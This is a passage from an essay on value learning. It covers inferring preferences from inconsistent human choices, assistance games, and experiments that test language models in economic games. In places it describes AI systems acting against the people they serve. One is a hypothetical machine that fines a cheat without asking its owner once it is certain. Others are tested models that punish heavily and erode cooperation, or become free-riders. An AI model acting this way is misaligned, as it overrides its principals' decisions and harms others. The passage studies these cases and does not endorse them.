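Xing looked for these loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. After he removed ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes between 32 models remained. Inconsistency around loops made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds. Chance produces some inconsistency even if each model has a single true score, but simulations of that case averaged 2.5 per cent, and fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2 per cent.

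This is good evidence that no single set of scores generated the votes, but weak evidence that attention is the reason. Voters asked different questions and may have wanted different things, and combining the votes of people who disagree can create loops even when everyone pays full attention. The result also became weaker when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models. The misfit was small, so one set of scores still predicted the votes almost as well as possible. A developer who only wants to know which chatbot people generally prefer can probably ignore the misfit. But a good average fit doesn't show whether the scores are right about a rare answer whose flaw most raters miss, such as the dangerous dose.

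### Someone who is still learning

People also choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. An observer sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. How much he can infer about her tastes depends on how he assumes she learns them.

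The weaker assumption is that her average loss per film, compared with always watching her favourite kind, shrinks towards zero. Computer scientists call someone like this a no-regret learner. The observer can then work out her favourite by predicting that she will choose whatever she chose last time. But in general he can't learn anything else. If she watches only thrillers, she may love them and hate everything else, or she may like all films equally, so he won't know what to suggest when there are no thrillers left.

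Under the stronger assumption, her estimates of the rewards approach the truth, and she keeps choosing with Boltzmann randomness. The observer can then recover the rewards from how often she watches each kind:

estimated reward = (ln(share of her viewing) − average of ln(share) over all the kinds) / k.

Suppose she ends up watching thrillers 66.5 per cent of the time, comedies 24.5 per cent and documentaries 9 per cent. If *k* is 1, thrillers are worth 1 more to her than comedies, which are worth 1 more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort the shares, but this distortion shrinks as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and keeps trying every kind of film. The formula gives only the differences between rewards, and the observer has to know *k* to get the sizes of those differences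 right.

As in the work by Chan and colleagues, the observer learns how strong a person's preferences are from the times she doesn't choose her favourite option. But the proof assumes that she learns which option is best. An observer who assumed the same of the people at the money machine would conclude that most of them wanted fewer coins. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of bounded rationality, because it requires people to know exactly what each option is worth before they choose at random.

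### Recording more than the choice

Votes alone can't distinguish a close comparison from a hidden difference, so Xing suggests recording how people reach their decisions. He reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. The response time carried more, but only about a thirtieth of what a perfectly informative answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question would provide.

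How long people looked at each bar gave a clue about defaults. For bars with the same true difference, an extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as making it one step closer to the target. But people may look longer at what they are already about to choose, so this doesn't show that looking affected their choice.

Response times are harder to interpret when people rate medical answers. A quick vote may mean that one answer was obviously better, or that the rater didn't check for a wrong dose. A slow vote may come from a careful rater or a slow reader. In the bar experiment, people's sensitivity to the same difference varied by a factor of six, so a developer would also need to know a lot about each rater.

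Changing the conditions is a more direct test. The developer could highlight the doses for half of the raters. If 55 per cent choose the safe answer without highlighting and 95 per cent choose it with highlighting, raters were missing the difference. If the figure stays at 55 per cent, the raters may not care about the difference, or may not understand why it matters. The test requires someone to suspect already that the dose is the problem. It also assumes that highlighting helps people see what they already care about, when it may make them care about whatever is highlighted. The assumption is easier to accept for a dangerous dose than for an answer's politeness.

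The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) directs people's attention in this way. A person first shows the robot how to do a task. For instance, they might carry a mug of coffee, keeping it well away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot works out from these demonstrations which features of the task the person handled consistently and which they neglected, and keeps only its estimates for the features handled consistently. A language model helps it ignore irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table.

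The robot then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected features, asks which they prefer, and tells them what to focus on. In simulations, these starting beliefs did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the starting beliefs and telling people what to focus on each significantly improved the learned rewards, and using both worked better than using either alone.

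Asking is a sensible way to avoid mistaking inattention for indifference. But the robot can ask only about features on the list its designers gave it, and it assumes that people consider only the features it mentions. It also has to trust the answer. A person who says the mug should stay further from people may have cared about this all along and forgotten it while moving the arm, or they may have had no view until the robot asked, like the woman in the cafeteria who wants whichever food she sees first.

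## Should an AI that reproduces human values copy human inefficiency?

Whether an AI should copy human inefficiency depends first on what it is for. An economist who tests a new price label on simulated shoppers wants them to miss the cheaper shop as often as real shoppers do. A man who asks a machine to buy him a kettle wants the £22 one from the cheaper shop. Copying errors is right for a simulation and usually wrong for an assistant, but designers can apply this rule only if they can tell which parts of human behaviour are errors.

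### Three machines in the same shop

A designer could build a machine that imitates what people do, one that infers a reward function from their behaviour and maximises it, or one that tries to help people while staying uncertain about what they want. They would treat the shopper, the punisher and the donor differently:

| | Imitates | Maximises an inferred reward | Helps while uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
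| Shopper | Buys the £30 kettle in the first shop | Buys the £22 kettle if its planner allows for ignorance, and the £30 one if it doesn't | Finds the £22 kettle and asks if he minds the walk |
| Punisher | Pays £1 to take £3 about as often as she does | Punishes whenever the inferred reward favours it, or never | Asks if she wants the man to lose money, and why |
| Donor | Gives about as much as he does | Gives whatever the inferred reward favours, which may be everything or nothing | Asks what he hopes the charity will do with the £50 |

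The imitator copies human limits that it doesn't share. It could check every shop in town in a second, but it stops at the first one because the person it learned from did. A quantilizer that used human behaviour as its base distribution would choose only from the better actions in that distribution. The imitator rarely does anything much worse than a person would, at least in situations like those it learned from. But it has no example of what the punisher would do if she could fine a thousand strangers at once, because she has never been able to.

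The maximiser can handle that situation because a reward function gives a number to outcomes that no person has faced. But the number depends on which planner the designer assumed. If the planner has a cost of information, the shopper's limited thinking stays out of the reward function, and the machine looks further than he did. Otherwise, the reward function includes a preference for the first shop.

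The third design comes from assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one utility function but only the person knows it. Benavoli and colleagues list the principles behind these games, taken from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

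Suppose the machine could fine a cheat on the punisher's behalf. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants this and a 40 per cent chance that she would regret it. The fine is worth 3 to her if she wants it and −4 if she would regret it, while doing nothing is worth 0.

| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Fines him without asking | 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2 |
| Asks her, if she always answers correctly | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
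| Asks her, if she answers correctly 80 per cent of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 4 = 1.12 |
| Asks her, if she answers at random | 0.6 × 0.5 × 3 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1 |

The machine should ask her unless her answers are nearly random. But if the machine is certain that she wants the fine, acting is worth 3, while asking someone who is right 80 per cent of the time is worth only 2.4, so it fines him without asking her. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. A machine will always leave the decision to a fully rational person, but it will leave the decision to a person with bounded rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. The example with random answers shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough.

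This is the most attractive of the three designs for an assistant, because the assistant doesn't have to decide in advance whether punishment is a value or a mistake. It still needs a normative assumption. The 80 per cent is how often she is assumed to be right about her own wishes, and her answers can't establish that figure because they are part of the behaviour being interpreted. Asking also takes up her time. A machine that asked the shopper about every kettle in town would bring back the effort he was trying to avoid.

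### Two ways to get punishment wrong

A machine can treat a human mistake as a value and preserve or amplify it, or treat a value as a mistake and remove it. It could make either error with costly punishment.

Suppose the woman who paid £1 to take £3 from a stranger had misread the rules and thought the £3 would go back into the common pot. She wanted to help the group. A machine that takes her choice at face value infers that she would pay at least 33p for each pound a cheat loses. If the machine can impose fines at a cost of only 1p for every £3, it can spend £100 to make cheats lose £30,000, and by its calculation the losses are worth far more than the £100. It then repeats her mistake, which cost her £1 in one game, wherever it can find a cheat.

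The machine could do similar damage even if she did want revenge. Most people limit how much they punish, as they did in the modified ultimatum game, perhaps because they lose something by punishing and their anger fades. A reward function that only counts the pounds cheats lose leaves this out, and the omission may never show up in data from games where punishment is expensive.

Suppose the designer decides punishment is an error, because it costs money and brings the punisher nothing. Four people send machines to play the public goods game, in which each player gets £20 a round and every £1 put in the pot pays each player 40p. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 0.4 × £80 = £32. The machines never punish, which saves each owner perhaps £1 a round. If free-riding then spreads until nobody contributes, each owner ends the round with only £20, losing £12 to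 save £1. The saving appears in the first round, but the loss builds up slowly and may look like somebody else's fault.

Fehr and Gächter's experiment suggests that this could happen, since contributions fell when players couldn't punish. It doesn't show that cooperation always depends on private punishment. Courts, contracts and reputations also discourage cheating, and machines might be able to make binding agreements that people can't.

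Whether removing punishment is a mistake also depends on why she punished. If she valued fairness, the machine has removed something she wanted, even if contributions don't fall. If she cared only about money and followed a rule that deterred cheats, the machine has the right utility function but loses the benefit of the rule because it evaluates each punishment separately. A designer could fix this by letting the machine choose a policy that other players know about, without adding a preference for revenge.

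A machine can make the same two errors with gifts. If it mistakes confusion in a public goods game for generosity, it will give away money its owner wanted to keep. It could also mistake the donor's £50 for carelessness and keep money he wanted to give, yet look like a good assistant because his bank balance would be higher.

### Do language models choose like people?

Developers usually train language models first to predict human writing and then to produce answers that people prefer, so the models combine the first two designs. Researchers have given these models many of the economic tests they give to people.

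In early tests, language models looked more rational than people. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), in 2023 Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, gifts and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in similar experiments. But each task involved only two goods and few budgets. A 2025 study by Wen also found that telling a model to act as, for example, a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent.

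More recent tests have had mixed results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, July 2026) reports how twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, chose between investments with different average returns and risks. All twelve disliked risk, and none preferred an investment with a lower return and a higher risk. Their preferences were rarely circular. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1 out of 1 on the test for this, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.857.

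The models did much worse when the presentation changed. Most clearly preferred one of two identical investments because of its position in the list. Adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the original two changed how strongly the models preferred one of those two over the other. On a scale where 1 means no effect, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment also changed their choices when a plainly worse lottery was available, so this error resembles a human one. The third option affected the models' actual choices only when they were nearly indifferent.

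*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also found large inconsistencies when models judged what someone would prefer from a description of their tastes. It hasn't yet compared these with people's inconsistencies on the same questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. So we can't tell from the 2023 finding whether current models are more consistent than people.

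### Language models in the games

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve freely downloadable models with published results for people. In the public goods game, groups of four copies of a model played ten rounds. These are the results for five of the models, with contributions as a share of what each player had and offers as a share of the sum to divide:

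| | First-round contribution | Last-round contribution | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57% | 79% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 22% |

Eight of the eleven models with complete results started with contributions close to the human level, but none finished close to it. People's contributions usually fall, while seven of the models gave more in the last round than in the first. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched people's average offer in the ultimatum game, and no model matched the 28 per cent that people give on average in dictator games.

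Burton-Chellew and West argue that people's contributions fall because confused players learn what pays. If so, these models reproduced how people start the game but not how they learn from it. If contributions fall because people stop giving when others give less, the models reproduced people's generosity but not its dependence on what others give. Either way, an observer who saw only the first round would think that most of the models behaved like people.

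Bin Tareaf also tested why models refuse low offers, by changing the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused got 40 points out of 100. To maximize points, a responder should then refuse anything below 40. R1-Distill, the only model in the group trained to reason, did this almost perfectly. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, getting 7 and 3 points less than if it had refused. Its limit was close to a third of the total, roughly where people start refusing in the ordinary game, so it seems to have copied a human habit into a game where the habit makes no sense. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, even 10 points when it could have had 40 for refusing, which is neither a human error nor a human social preference.

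The results for punishment are the most relevant to the two errors. Players could spend a point to take three from another player, and in most groups they did so in nearly every run. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, the option to punish reduced final contributions, by as much as 53 percentage points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. These models reproduced punishment without the cooperation it supports among people.

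Much of this behaviour was also fragile. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. The largest of the twelve models had 32 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have, so stronger models may behave differently. But greater ability needn't make them more like people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies and generations have become alike in competition but not in cooperation.

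### Fitting values and errors together

None of these tests separates a model's preferences from how well it acts on them. A model that contributes little to a common pot may put little weight on other players, or it may fail to plan beyond the current round. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to estimate both at once. They warn that an observer who assumes perfect maximisation will mistake a model's systematic errors for its preferences.

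Their utility function, apart from a fixed scale, is

U = m × ((1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money) − e × (gap between them) + n × environmental benefit.

The number *a* measures the model's altruism, from 0 if only its own money counts to 1 if only its partner's does. The other weights measure how much money, inequality and the environment count. A separate set of numbers describes the model's errors: how reliably it takes better actions, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks at random.

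Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each answered standard questions about dividing money and helping the environment. Each model also played three games with a partner whose strategy it knew: a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss, and a game about using a resource that could run out.

In the questions, all three models gave their partner's money roughly as much weight as their own, which means an *a* of about 0.5. In the games, *a* was close to zero. If we ignore inequality and the environment, a model with an *a* of 0.5 should give up a token whenever its partner gains more than one, while a model with an *a* of 0.05 should do so only when its partner gains more than 19. The models also earned more for themselves in the final round than their answers to the questions predicted. There was nothing left to plan for in that round, so poor planning can't explain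 the whole difference between their answers and their play.

People can be inconsistent in a similar way, as the students were in Blanco and colleagues' four games. But Abels and colleagues had no human players, so we can't say whether the models were more inconsistent than people.

They also gave the models 24 descriptions of what to care about, which the models broadly followed. When the descriptions called for an *a* of 0 or 1, the models averaged 0.05 and 0.93 in the games. Other instructions worked less well. Models told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.98 in the shared-loss game but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

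Estimating a model's values and errors together predicted its new choices better than assuming that it pursued its instructions perfectly. On most measures, this approach also did better than estimating values alone and assuming near-perfect choices. Estimates from one game usually helped to predict behaviour in another, which suggests that they reflect something more lasting than one set of answers. But as Abels and colleagues acknowledge, better predictions don't prove that they have separated values from errors correctly.

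On this evidence, language models copy some human errors and social preferences, but not reliably, and they also make errors of their own. A designer can't assume that a model has human values because it was trained on human writing, or that it avoids human mistakes because it is more consistent than people in some tasks.

Designers can, however, change a model's preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have two different attitudes to risk, both chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched each. Designers still have to decide which preferences a model should have.

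### What should the designer aim at?

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that you can't tell people's values from their errors by their behaviour alone, has proposed building a utility function from partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make in their heads, such as "I'd rather he paid a fine than got away with it". A machine would collect a person's partial preferences, use her views about her own preferences to resolve conflicts, and combine the results into one function.

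Armstrong doesn't claim that this would discover a function already in her head. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, he compares two questions. Whether a teapot is orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars has a definite answer, even if nobody finds out. Whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup, when Diego Maradona scored with his hand, depends on what we mean by winning. Armstrong thinks questions about human values are more like the second. If a learning method gives a bad result, someone who believes in a true reward function will try to make the method more accurate. The better question is whether the method is a good definition of what people value.

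This avoids the problem of the inner rational agent, but it makes the rules for combining preferences very important. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* uses proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to give a reason to doubt that any such rules could be satisfactory for decisions about whole populations. Most people would accept that adding happy people to the world while making everyone else happier doesn't make it worse, and that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Together with two similar principles about equality, these rank outcomes in a circle, so no ranking of all outcomes can satisfy all four. A machine that learns such a ranking from human answers therefore has to violate at least one of them.

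Eckersley suggests leaving some comparisons open. At least two must stay open, because if only one did, the others in the circle would together settle it. This fits the third design, since a machine could ask for help when it reaches an open comparison. The problem matters much less for small choices such as buying a kettle. Armstrong could also reply that a definition may violate an intuition if the alternatives are worse, but somebody would then have to say which intuitions to give up.

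Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition in 2004. A machine would predict what we would choose if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to "the people we wished we were", then act on the wishes that people came to share. This works well for the shopper, who would buy the £22 kettle if he knew about it. For the woman at the dessert trolley, the machine would follow her resolution if she wishes she were someone who kept it. It is less clear whether the punisher would still want revenge after thinking for longer, or how much longer she should think.

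The main objection is that nobody knows whether this process would settle on a result, or whether only one result is possible. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on LessWrong, raises both questions, which correspond to the first two of Hadamard's conditions for a well-posed problem. The third condition is also in doubt, because a small change in the order in which people learned things might lead them to different values. The post adds that Yudkowsky reportedly considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

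The post proposes evolutionary psychology as a better starting point. It defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, including the compromises that allow them to live in groups. A machine could research these preferences. The definition also helps explain error, since a preference that served people well on the savannah may serve them badly now. The author doesn't expect the result to be a single utility function, because evolved moral intuitions rank some outcomes clearly and leave many others unranked.

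But the author admits that evolutionary psychology doesn't determine what to do about the errors it reveals. In the author's example, our love of sugar now causes diabetes. A machine could respect that love, or replace it with what we would want if we had evolved for modern life. To decide, the author resorts to something like extrapolated volition. Anonymous punishment raises the same difficulty. Even if it evolved because punishers built reputations in small groups, the woman may still care about fairness when nobody is watching.

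A commenter also objected that evolved values conflict and aren't safe to copy, because they include ambition, dominance and tribal loyalty. The author replied that only the values most people share would count, and that a machine should serve human interests without having a survival instinct. These limits would reduce some of the danger, but most people may want to see cheats suffer, and a machine that copied only shared values could still pursue that at scale.

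Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against starting from preferences, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The punisher wants the stranger to lose money because he cheated, and if she learned that he had misunderstood the rules, she might want him to have it back. A number for how much she values his loss leaves out her reason, so it doesn't show when she would change her mind. They think learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

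Instead, they want each AI system to follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A system that enforced rules, for example, might have to hear both sides and keep penalties in proportion, however angry the victims were. Such standards offer some protection against both errors with punishment, because they allow enforcement without making anyone's suffering a goal.

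The main difficulty with these standards is that people may disagree about them as much as they disagree about values, and they negotiate with the same limited attention and biases. An agreement can also favour those with more power, as it could for Gauthier's constrained maximisers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are offering a research agenda, not a decisive argument. A role also cannot replace preferences altogether. A good shopping assistant should tell the man about the £22 kettle, but it still has to find out whether he would rather save the £8 or go straight home.
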